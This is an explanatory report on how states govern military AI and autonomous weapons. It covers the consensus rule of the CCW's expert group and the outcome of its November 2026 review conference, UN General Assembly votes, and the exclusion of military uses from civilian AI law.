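# Forums for governing military AI: bilateral talks, small coalitions and universal bodies

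## Why military AI is negotiated in so many places

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is any use of AI by armed forces, from ordering spare parts to choosing targets. No single treaty or body governs it. States discuss it at Geneva meetings on a weapons convention, in the UN General Assembly, at summits that the Netherlands began in 2023, in talks between the United States and China, and inside alliances and regional groups. Many governments take part in several of these forums at once, each of which has its own rules.

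Military AI is negotiated in many places partly because of how states brought AI into diplomacy. They added it to the agendas of existing organisations and also founded new frameworks for AI alone, according to Natorski (2025) in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The other reason is that states disagree about the goal. Many want new binding law, beginning with autonomous weapons, while states with strong militaries and advanced AI tend to be cautious or opposed, according to *AI in the Military Domain*, Just Security's analysis of the UN talks of June 2026. Governments that want a treaty will rarely prefer the same forum as those that want to avoid one.

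### What counts as military AI

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), covers weapons and "systems that support military operations", which is a broad category. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), published in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that governments mentioned surveillance, cyber defence, logistics, training, peacekeeping and strategic analysis when they sent the UN secretary-general their views in 2025.

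Autonomous weapons, one part of this field, select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. UN documents call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Israel's Harpy, an old example, circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on a transmitter it detects. The crew that launches it does not pick the particular radar. Newer types use AI to recognise a vehicle or a person. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not on a wide scale.

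Decision-support software leaves the final decision to a person. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017, used image recognition to mark objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Analysts reviewed the marks, and people decided whether to act on them. This may differ less from an autonomous weapon in practice than on paper, since an officer with a few seconds to approve a machine's suggestion may add very little to it. Governments told the secretary-general that one danger was the shrinking time for targeting decisions, and in many submissions they placed the risks of military AI above all in systems that support decisions to use force.

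This distinction has directly increased the number of forums. The body with the longest record on military AI is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its remit is lethal autonomous weapons, which excludes software like Maven however much that software shapes a strike. States that wanted to discuss such software had to do so elsewhere. Those discussions began in earnest only in 2023, and states' positions are less developed than on autonomous weapons. In 2024, 73 states sent the secretary-general their views on autonomous weapons, but only 31 sent views on the rest of military AI a year later.

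### Kinds of forum

A bilateral forum is a set of talks between two states, here mainly the United States and China. A minilateral forum, such as a defence partnership, has a limited number of members chosen for their shared interests or their influence on an issue. A universal forum is open to every state on equal terms.

A forum is "universal" if every state has the right to take part, even if many do not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN members held three days of exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, the first gathering on military AI under UN auspices. The United States stayed away, but the meeting was still universal in the sense Just Security proposes, because the United States could have attended. The CCW is universal in the same sense, although dozens of states have never joined it. Those states may attend the GGE but have no say in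 its decisions.

An ad hoc coalition is a group of states that forms for one purpose. It may work inside or outside a standing organisation. For example, before the CCW's review conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed that the parties open negotiations on autonomous weapons. The seven states acted as a coalition but remained subject to the CCW's rules because they worked within it.

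The word "multilateral" does not classify these forums well. Political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition, which Natorski adopts, is coordination among three or more states under general principles, and many minilateral groups would qualify. Other scholars treat minilateral groups and coalitions as distinct from multilateralism. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are also hard to label. They are open to every state except Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine.

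How a forum makes decisions, the legal form of its results and the subjects it covers affect what it can produce as much as its membership does. The CCW and the General Assembly are both universal, and both took up autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2026, but a single state can block a decision only in the CCW.

### One objector under different rules

Suppose that 128 states, the number of CCW parties, consider a proposal to negotiate a treaty, and that 127 are in favour and one is against.

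| Decision rule | What the proposal needs | Result at 127 to 1 | Fewest states that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | Fails | 1 |
| Two-thirds majority | 86 votes | Passes | 43 |
| Simple majority | 65 votes | Passes | 64 |

The CCW decides by consensus, while the General Assembly can vote. Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for "important questions", which include recommendations on maintaining international peace and security. The Assembly's committees, where most texts begin, need only a simple majority. Abstentions are left out of both calculations. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The 79 were 43% of the states that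 took part but 58% of those that voted yes or no, which was enough in committee but would have fallen short of two-thirds.

Consensus differs a little from unanimity because there is no vote. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and silence counts as assent, so a state can let through a text it dislikes. Much of the rule's effect comes during drafting. Everyone knows that one objection will block the text, so the drafters cut and soften it until no one objects. For example, Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the November 2026 review conference. The parties settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

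Three weeks earlier, by contrast, a lone objector had failed to block a draft resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. On 29 October the committee adopted the draft, on the illicit trade in small arms, by 178 votes to 1, with only the United States against (日本時事新聞, *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対*, 2026). The resolution had passed without a vote from 2022 to 2025. Under a strict consensus rule, the United States could have blocked it in 2026.

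Many diplomats and campaigners blame consensus for the slow pace of arms control. Defenders of consensus answer that states will not discuss their own weapons in a forum where others can outvote them on national security, which is why many major military powers want to keep talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW. Both points seem right. States can adopt a text by vote over an objection, but the vote does not oblige the objecting state to do anything, and how much that matters depends on the kind of text.

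### Declarations, resolutions and treaties

A political declaration is a public commitment that states endorse without taking on a legal obligation. Governments can agree on one quickly because no parliament has to ratify it. If a state breaks its commitment, other governments can criticise it but have no legal claim. Governments can also lose interest quickly. The United States led a declaration on military AI in 2023 and has since suspended its efforts on it.

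UN General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations to states, but the Assembly does direct much of the UN's own work. In its 2024 resolution on military AI, the Assembly "encourages" states to assess the implications of the technology and "requests" the secretary-general to collect their views and write a report. States didn't have to assess anything, but the secretary-general had to write the report, which came out in June 2025 and led to the Geneva exchanges a year later. States can therefore start a study, a meeting or even a negotiation through a General Assembly vote, but they can't use one to impose a legal duty on an army.

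To create legally binding duties, states need a treaty or a protocol attached to one. Many articles in the 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, open with "Each Party shall". The word "Party" matters because a treaty creates duties only for the states that join it. If a majority adopted a ban on autonomous weapons over Russian and American objections, the ban would bind its members but not Russia or the United States.

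Before states can negotiate a treaty, they usually need a mandate, a decision that sets the negotiating body's task, deadline and rules. Disputes about mandates often determine how far a process can go. The GGE's new mandate runs through 2027 and 2028 and leaves open whether the outcome will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will return to that question when the drafting is over.

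### What the civilian rules leave out

The talks are also spread across forums because some forums cover only part of what states want to discuss. The CCW's discussions centre on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. States that also wanted to discuss police use of autonomous weapons, or the spread of these weapons to armed groups, welcomed the chance to do so at UN consultations in New York in May 2025.

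The large AI agreements of recent years were deliberately written to exclude military uses. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems in so far as they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the technology or the type of user. Under the Act's *Recital 24*, a company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but an army's own use of that system stays outside it. If an army's system later goes to the police, the Act applies to the police use. One reason the recital gives for the exclusion is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and left the military exclusion in place.

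Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention, matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law. The European Commission (2025) noted that the defence exclusion follows the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

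The UN also discusses civilian and military AI separately. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual global dialogue on AI governance. The preamble of the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the work of both to "the non-military domain". The 2024 resolution on military AI, in turn, "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". A general-purpose model sold to both hospitals and an army therefore falls under two separate UN discussions.

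Despite these exclusions, humanitarian law applies to an attack whether or not software helped to plan it, as the Assembly has affirmed. But the exclusions mean that the main existing source of rules written specifically for AI does not cover armed forces, so any such rules for them have to come from somewhere else. This explains the need for at least one separate forum. Disputes over decision rules, legal form and scope do more to explain why there are so many. Just Security warns that having so many forums scatters effort and causes "process fatigue", since states of all sizes already struggle to keep up with the UN's working groups on cyber, space and biological weapons.

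### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

- **November 2013:** CCW parties agree to begin discussing autonomous weapons.
- **2017:** The CCW's GGE starts work.
- **October 2021:** NATO adopts an AI strategy.
- **February 2023:** The first REAIM summit meets in The Hague, where the United States presents its Political Declaration. Latin American and Caribbean states confer in Costa Rica.
- **July 2023:** The UN Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
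- **December 2023:** The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons.
- **September 2024:** The second REAIM summit meets in Seoul.
- **November 2024:** The presidents of the United States and China discuss AI and nuclear weapons in Lima.
- **December 2024:** The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on military AI.
- **May 2025:** UN members hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York.
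- **February 2026:** The third REAIM summit meets in A Coruña.
- **June 2026:** UN members hold exchanges on military AI in Geneva.
- **October 2026:** The First Committee takes up autonomous weapons again.
- **November 2026:** The CCW holds its Seventh Review Conference in Geneva.
- **December 2026:** Two forums have work ahead in 2027: the GGE under its new mandate, and REAIM with a fourth summit in Nairobi in April.

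## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its consensus rule

The CCW is a short framework treaty with five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon or hazard: weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols and has no duties under those it does not accept.

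This design lets the parties add rules for a new weapon without rewriting the treaty. In 1995 they adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people before anyone had used them in war, so it is the usual precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report on the CCW's latest review conference. Many supporters of new law want a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, which the parties can add only by consensus.

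### From discussion to drafting

In November 2013 the parties agreed to begin informal expert talks on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and reported to the parties each time. The parties review the treaty about every five years, and at their Fifth Review Conference in December 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work more formally. The GGE consists of government delegations. Its "experts" speak for their governments, and many are diplomats or military lawyers.

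The GGE's main early product was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. The principles state that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Few governments had to change their plans to accept them. The principles leave open how much control a person must have over an attack, and the group repeatedly failed to agree on this. At one of its earlier sessions, Russia and the United States objected to treating human control as a critical issue, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, follows the talks closely and favours a ban.

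At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, Switzerland (2021), speaking for 16 states, among them Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said the group's latest results had "disappointed us deeply". The parties gave the group a new mandate to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). A Brazilian chair, Ambassador Damico, later circulated draft conclusions with both prohibitions and regulations. According to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of organisations that campaigns for a treaty, almost every delegation worked on them constructively for four days, but Russia objected throughout, and the effort collapsed on the last day. The group did adopt a report in May 2023, in which states agreed that they must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts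 2023 report* (2023).

In November 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Elements" are parts such as a definition or a list of limits. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so states that disagreed about the goal could still work on the same text. This was the group's first three-year mandate. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, later explained that the parties had wanted it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but the group needed the full three years.

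### The rolling text and its two tiers

The chair from 2024 was Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva. He used a "rolling text", a single draft divided by subject into "boxes", which he revised as delegations commented on it. Sharing one draft kept delegations working on the same sentences instead of promoting rival papers.

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government can therefore accept a paragraph provisionally while it waits to see the whole text, and any government can reopen a settled paragraph as late as the last day.

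The December version describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target by itself. Because the definition covers combinations, a launcher, a distant radar and the software that connects them can together form one autonomous weapon, even if none of them could choose and attack a target alone.

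The talks have long centred on a two-tier approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that do not comply with existing international law and regulate the others, as Reuters (2026) summarised it in March. Under most versions, a drone that searches a city for anything resembling a fighter, and whose operators cannot foresee what it will hit, would be a candidate for the ban. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably be regulated. The navy could keep it but would have to limit where, for how long and against what it operates.

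Most of the argument is about what belongs in the first tier. A ban on only those weapons that soldiers could never use lawfully would cover weapons that are already illegal to use, though it might still help by making clearer to engineers and commanders what to avoid. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role as guardian of humanitarian law, wants two bans that go further, on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and on those that target people. In its August 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC warned that users will probably not know who or what such weapons will strike, or when and where.

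In September 2025, delegations also disagreed about what the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025). The phrase was flexible enough to cover both a ship's gun and a drone, which made it easier to accept but harder to apply. Reaching Critical Will also reported that in early 2026 some participants complained that the draft no longer included language the group had agreed earlier on predictability, reliability and traceability.

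A third dispute was over the word "lethal". A state that wants narrow rules has reason to keep the word, because an instrument on "lethal" weapons may not cover an autonomous weapon that wounds people or destroys only equipment. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* warns that some types of autonomous weapon could remain completely unregulated.

### What the group agreed in September 2026

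The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced an agreement among 128 countries, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. After more than a decade of talks, states had a common description of the weapons.

The description keeps the core of the December draft and refers to systems that can cause death. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. It therefore still does not cover targeting software that only recommends a strike.

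The report also lists measures for complying with humanitarian law. States should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and set suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation. Where feasible, they should be able to stop or disable the weapon. They should also guard against biased data and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These measures are practical enough that an army could write them into its rules, but they come with qualifiers such as "where feasible", and the report has no legal force.

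日本時事新聞 reported that the ICRC told the parties the group had been unable to agree on the content of prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, campaigners called omitting weapons designed to strike people a major failing and said that the United States, Russia and their allies had spent the week weakening the draft. The broadcaster also said the text affirmed the need for "meaningful human control". That description seems generous if control means only a responsible chain of command, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon without knowing what it will hit.

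### Counting the supporters

A growing number of states wanted to move from discussing the rolling text to negotiating. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement for 42 countries saying they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW" on the basis of the text. By the group's last session a year later, 47 countries supported an updated version.

Automated Decision Research then added up all individual and joint statements and found that 76 states favoured negotiating on that basis. Of these, 70 were CCW parties, about 55% of the 128 parties. No more than 70 states joined any single statement, and the 76 had endorsed versions of the text dating from May 2025 to the start of the final session. Some of them might not have considered the weaker report of 4 September a good enough basis.

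Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that support a legally binding instrument in any forum. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, JURIST reported. Those counted as "open to" negotiating include some undecided governments. Automated Decision Research is the research team of Stop Killer Robots, so these figures all come from people who want a treaty. They are still plausible, because on 29 October 163 states voted in the First Committee for a resolution urging CCW parties to move to negotiations, and five voted against.

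The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called for a treaty by the end of 2026, as participants recalled in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The two appealed again in August 2026 and described the group's work as "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with three different plans for the GGE's next mandate. The seven-state coalition, which included Austria and Brazil, wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the question, had proposed a slower timetable on 23 October (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had submitted a plan for a voluntary instrument.

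| Plan | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of unspecified legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued in its working paper of 4 November that governments could update a non-binding text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about speed has some merit, but the US timetable rather weakens it by allowing about three years for the first version alone.

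Russia likewise maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. It also raised procedural objections and cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The seven states answered that the parties should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. Most participating governments agreed with them that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

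Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, according to Løvold. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working, which is the main purpose of a review conference. They also dropped the preamble of the final declaration. The final document does not record who objected or why.

Much of the bargaining took place in private, and the most detailed published account is by Løvold, a critic of the outcome. Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening the main parts of the plan were in square brackets, which drafters use to mark disputed words. Delegations had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed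 a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is already a framework.

During the night the treaty's supporters gave way repeatedly. They first replaced the framework protocol with a plain protocol. Then they accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that the parties would presume to be a protocol, and later they dropped the presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still called for the parties to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3.30 a.m. both were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. Delegates in the corridors said that the Russian head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, no text containing "negotiate" could have passed that night.

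### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

Under the final document, the GGE is to draft an instrument by consensus, again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how to put them into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

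The Swiss foreign ministry described the task more simply, as a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument aimed at regulating the use of" these weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces the opening of its statement. The new mandate goes further than earlier ones, as a comparison of the tasks shows:

| Decision | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology |
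| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form |

The word "elaborate", which replaced "negotiate" in the early hours of Saturday, was already in the 2021 mandate, but states must now elaborate a complete instrument. In practice, delegations that draft a text line by line and bargain over each sentence do much the same work under either verb. But a government that agrees to elaborate an instrument has not accepted that a treaty is the aim, as it would have by agreeing to negotiate a protocol.

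The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. It gets 20 meeting days over two years, compared with 30 under Schialer's plan. The chair will brief the parties on its progress in November 2027, and the report is due at their 2028 meeting. The parties also added one full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention.

### A step forward or a missed opportunity

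Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the decision "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". According to Ticinonews' *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), its foreign ministry said the result proved that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions. The ministry acknowledged that most states had wanted a mandate for a binding instrument and that the consensus rule had made this impossible for now, and said the main work still lay ahead. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), tired negotiators insisted that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still function.

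The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, but it saw a strong signal in the number of states that had asked for one. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay puts civilians at risk because armed forces are already using the technology on the battlefield. Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted, a process that commits them to nothing and either can stop.

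The proposals support part of Løvold's conclusion. The seven states lost their protocol, their deadline and more than half of the meeting days they had asked for in 2027. But the United States also compromised. It had proposed a text that would be non-binding from the start and a report in 2031, but accepted a report in 2028 and a recommendation on whether the text should be binding. Russia seems to have come closest to getting what it wanted, at least on the wording it rejected.

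Switzerland is right that the parties have moved from collecting elements to writing an instrument. The ICRC's regret is also justified, because the two bans it considers most important are no closer to adoption than before the conference. The value of this step depends on whether the states that resisted a treaty mandate will accept a treaty once they have seen a draft, and nothing they said in November suggests that they will.

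### Keeping the powers in the room

The main argument for consensus is that rules on weapons matter most to the states that have the weapons. Japan argued to the UN in 2024 that, in a severe security environment, rules need agreement to be effective and all the relevant states must take part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 wrote that if Russia, China and North Korea stayed out of a protocol, Japan would have new duties while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. The United States similarly said in Geneva in September 2025 that the talks needed both quality and consensus.

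The rule does appear to keep the United States and Russia in the talks. The United States stayed away from the UN's exchanges on military AI in June 2026, but by Automated Decision Research's count, both it and Russia spoke at least ten times at each of the GGE's two sessions that year. The argument does not extend to North Korea, which has never joined the CCW, and the consensus rule gives it no reason to attend.

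Consensus has also produced real prohibitions, such as the ban on blinding lasers. But that ban is probably a weaker precedent for autonomous weapons than it seems. Few armed forces had built their plans around blinding lasers, so states gave up little by banning them. Major militaries are investing heavily in autonomy and expect important advantages from it. Consensus works best when no state has much to lose, and some of the states whose consent matters most would be among the biggest losers from a ban on autonomous weapons.

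The opposing argument is that the same rule gives these states a veto. Every party has one in principle, and Austria or Mexico could have blocked the November mandate as easily as Russia could have blocked a stronger one. But the veto gives more bargaining power to a state that is content with the existing situation. Without a decision, the GGE's mandate would have expired at the end of 2026, leaving no new rules on autonomous weapons and no talks about them under the CCW. Russia could accept that outcome much more easily than the treaty's supporters could, which helps explain why the supporters made most of the concessions on the last night.

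A state can also use its veto to keep the meeting itself from proceeding normally. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the parties restricted the participation of observers, so the annual meeting had to continue informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting was shortened, with no general debate, and lasted 31 minutes, Reaching Critical Will reported. The agenda was blocked in 2026, making it the third year in a row without a normal meeting. It is hard to see how campaigners' attendance as observers could affect a vital security interest, which is what defenders of consensus usually expect a state to protect with its veto.

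In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that if states waited, they would be "overtaken by technological developments". A slow process does little harm while a weapon is still hypothetical, but once armies have bought it, trained with it and come to depend on it, they have a stronger reason to object to restrictions.

Voting would not necessarily produce better results with the same states. If the parties could outvote Russia and the United States, both might leave, and even if they stayed, neither would have to join the resulting protocol. Consensus works well for spelling out how existing law applies, because the major powers' agreement gives the text much of its value. In September 2026 that work produced limits on targets, duration and area that Russia and the United States both accepted, even if only on paper. Consensus is much harder to defend when the parties are deciding whether to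 prohibit something that a major power wants to keep. In such cases, some governments have made treaties outside the CCW, without the objectors.

The consensus rule will apply at least twice more to the current talks. The GGE must adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so Russia or the United States could keep a recommendation for a binding protocol out of it. If the report includes the recommendation, the parties must also agree on it by consensus.

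## The UN General Assembly and decisions by vote

Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, and none has a veto. Since 2023, supporters of rules on military AI have used the Assembly to order reports and meetings that a single state could have blocked in the CCW. Austria leads a series of resolutions on autonomous weapons, while the Netherlands and South Korea lead another on military AI as a whole.

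### From committee to plenary

Most of the work takes place in the First Committee, which includes every UN member and meets in October and early November. Delegations make general speeches, discuss one subject at a time and then vote on draft resolutions. The state that writes a draft, which diplomats call the penholder, negotiates the wording in informal meetings and looks for co-sponsors.

The First Committee can adopt a draft without a vote if nobody objects, but any delegation may request a vote on the whole text or on a single paragraph. A government can therefore support a resolution while opposing part of it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the committee adopted 63 drafts in 2025, only 14 of them without a vote, and delegations requested 160 votes on drafts or parts of drafts.

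The committee only recommends drafts to the full Assembly, or plenary, which votes again, usually in December. A draft that passes there becomes a resolution. Because the same states vote both times, the outcome rarely changes, though the vote totals do. The military AI draft of 2025 received 163 votes in the committee on 6 November and 167 in the plenary on 1 December. A rise of a few votes from one year to the next may therefore mean only that more delegates were present.

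The Assembly orders reports and meetings, and it also leaves a public record of where each government stands. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows in 85 pages how each state voted that autumn, often paragraph by paragraph.

A majority vote doesn't guarantee that the UN has the money to carry out a resolution. Before the vote on the 2025 military AI draft, the committee's secretary estimated that the three-day meeting it called for would cost about $78,000, mostly for interpretation and documents. The secretary added that whether the UN could hold the meeting would depend on available cash, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the session. The sum is tiny for an intergovernmental meeting, but the UN was so short of cash that autumn that delegations had to consider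 the expense of every draft.

### Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons

The Assembly adopted Austria's first resolution, 78/241, in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A year later the Assembly adopted the second, 79/62, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. This resolution set up the New York consultations of May 2025.

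Russia said afterwards that the consultations had amounted to a limited number of states repeating well-known positions. The consultations didn't produce any rules, and many of the speakers had made the same arguments in Geneva for years. But they let states raise subjects that the CCW's talks largely leave out.

In resolution 80/57, adopted on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, the Assembly encouraged states to hold further exchanges. It also called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution did not create a new process. Austria had used the Assembly's majority to support the CCW rather than bypass it, while the GGE still had a year left to finish its work. Just Security expected Austria to wait for the CCW's November 2026 decision before considering a separate process in the Assembly.

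The six opponents were Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had not opposed either of the earlier resolutions. China abstained, as did Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. China says publicly that it favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but its abstention suggests it is less eager for negotiations than that position implies.

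The committee voted on Austria's next text on 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the CCW's review conference. Stop Killer Robots reported the result under the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A year earlier, the committee had adopted Austria's text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the same group. Support held steady or grew slightly, even though the text now urged the CCW's parties to move to negotiations.

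The vote gave the treaty's supporters more leverage in Geneva, but not enough to keep the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The GGE will now continue until 2028, so states that want a process in the Assembly must decide whether to wait for it to finish. Their next regular opportunity to propose one is the First Committee's session in autumn 2027.

### A second track for military AI as a whole

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, introduced their first resolution in 2024. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 that December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States voted in favour.

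The resolution's main product was a June 2025 report by the secretary-general, António Guterres (document A/80/78). It combines governments' views with his observations and conclusions, and covers opportunities and challenges, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and possible next steps. Russia sent a detailed contribution although it had voted against the resolution ordering the report. In September 2025, Guterres told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm".

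The sponsors' second resolution, 80/58, added a three-day meeting in Geneva. The Dutch delegate presented this as part of a gradual, open-ended approach, since some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies.

Even so, delegations disagreed over what to call the meeting. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, describes the negotiations in *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Few liked the suggestion of a series of webinars. Some delegations wanted assurances that the meeting would have no official status and would not prejudge their future positions. The sponsors settled on "informal exchanges", which was vague enough for most delegations to accept. The exchanges were required to produce only a factual summary. Ong points out that this made them the most formal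 UN process on military AI so far.

The plenary adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China voted in favour.

### What the majority disagreed about

Some of the 163 states that supported the draft in committee had reservations about its content. Before the final vote, the committee voted separately on 14 paragraphs. Each passed easily, but the explanations delegations gave show that they agreed on little beyond the need to talk.

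Much of the disagreement was about the word "responsible", which the sponsors had taken from the summits. Mexico voted for the resolution but objected to its repeated use of the phrase "responsible use" because UN members had never agreed on what it meant. Mexico also complained that the text treated talks among small groups of like-minded countries as inclusive exchanges, and that the sponsors had resisted clear references to human control. Iran, which abstained, called "responsible application" ambiguous and selective. Russia described the draft as an attempt to promote an exclusively Western approach.

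Egypt was in the core group that supported the sponsors, but it wanted a stronger text. It argued that the resolution should not give the opportunities of military AI as much weight as its dangers. Russia, by contrast, said the draft exaggerated the risks of AI and argued that AI can make weapons more effective and reduce errors.

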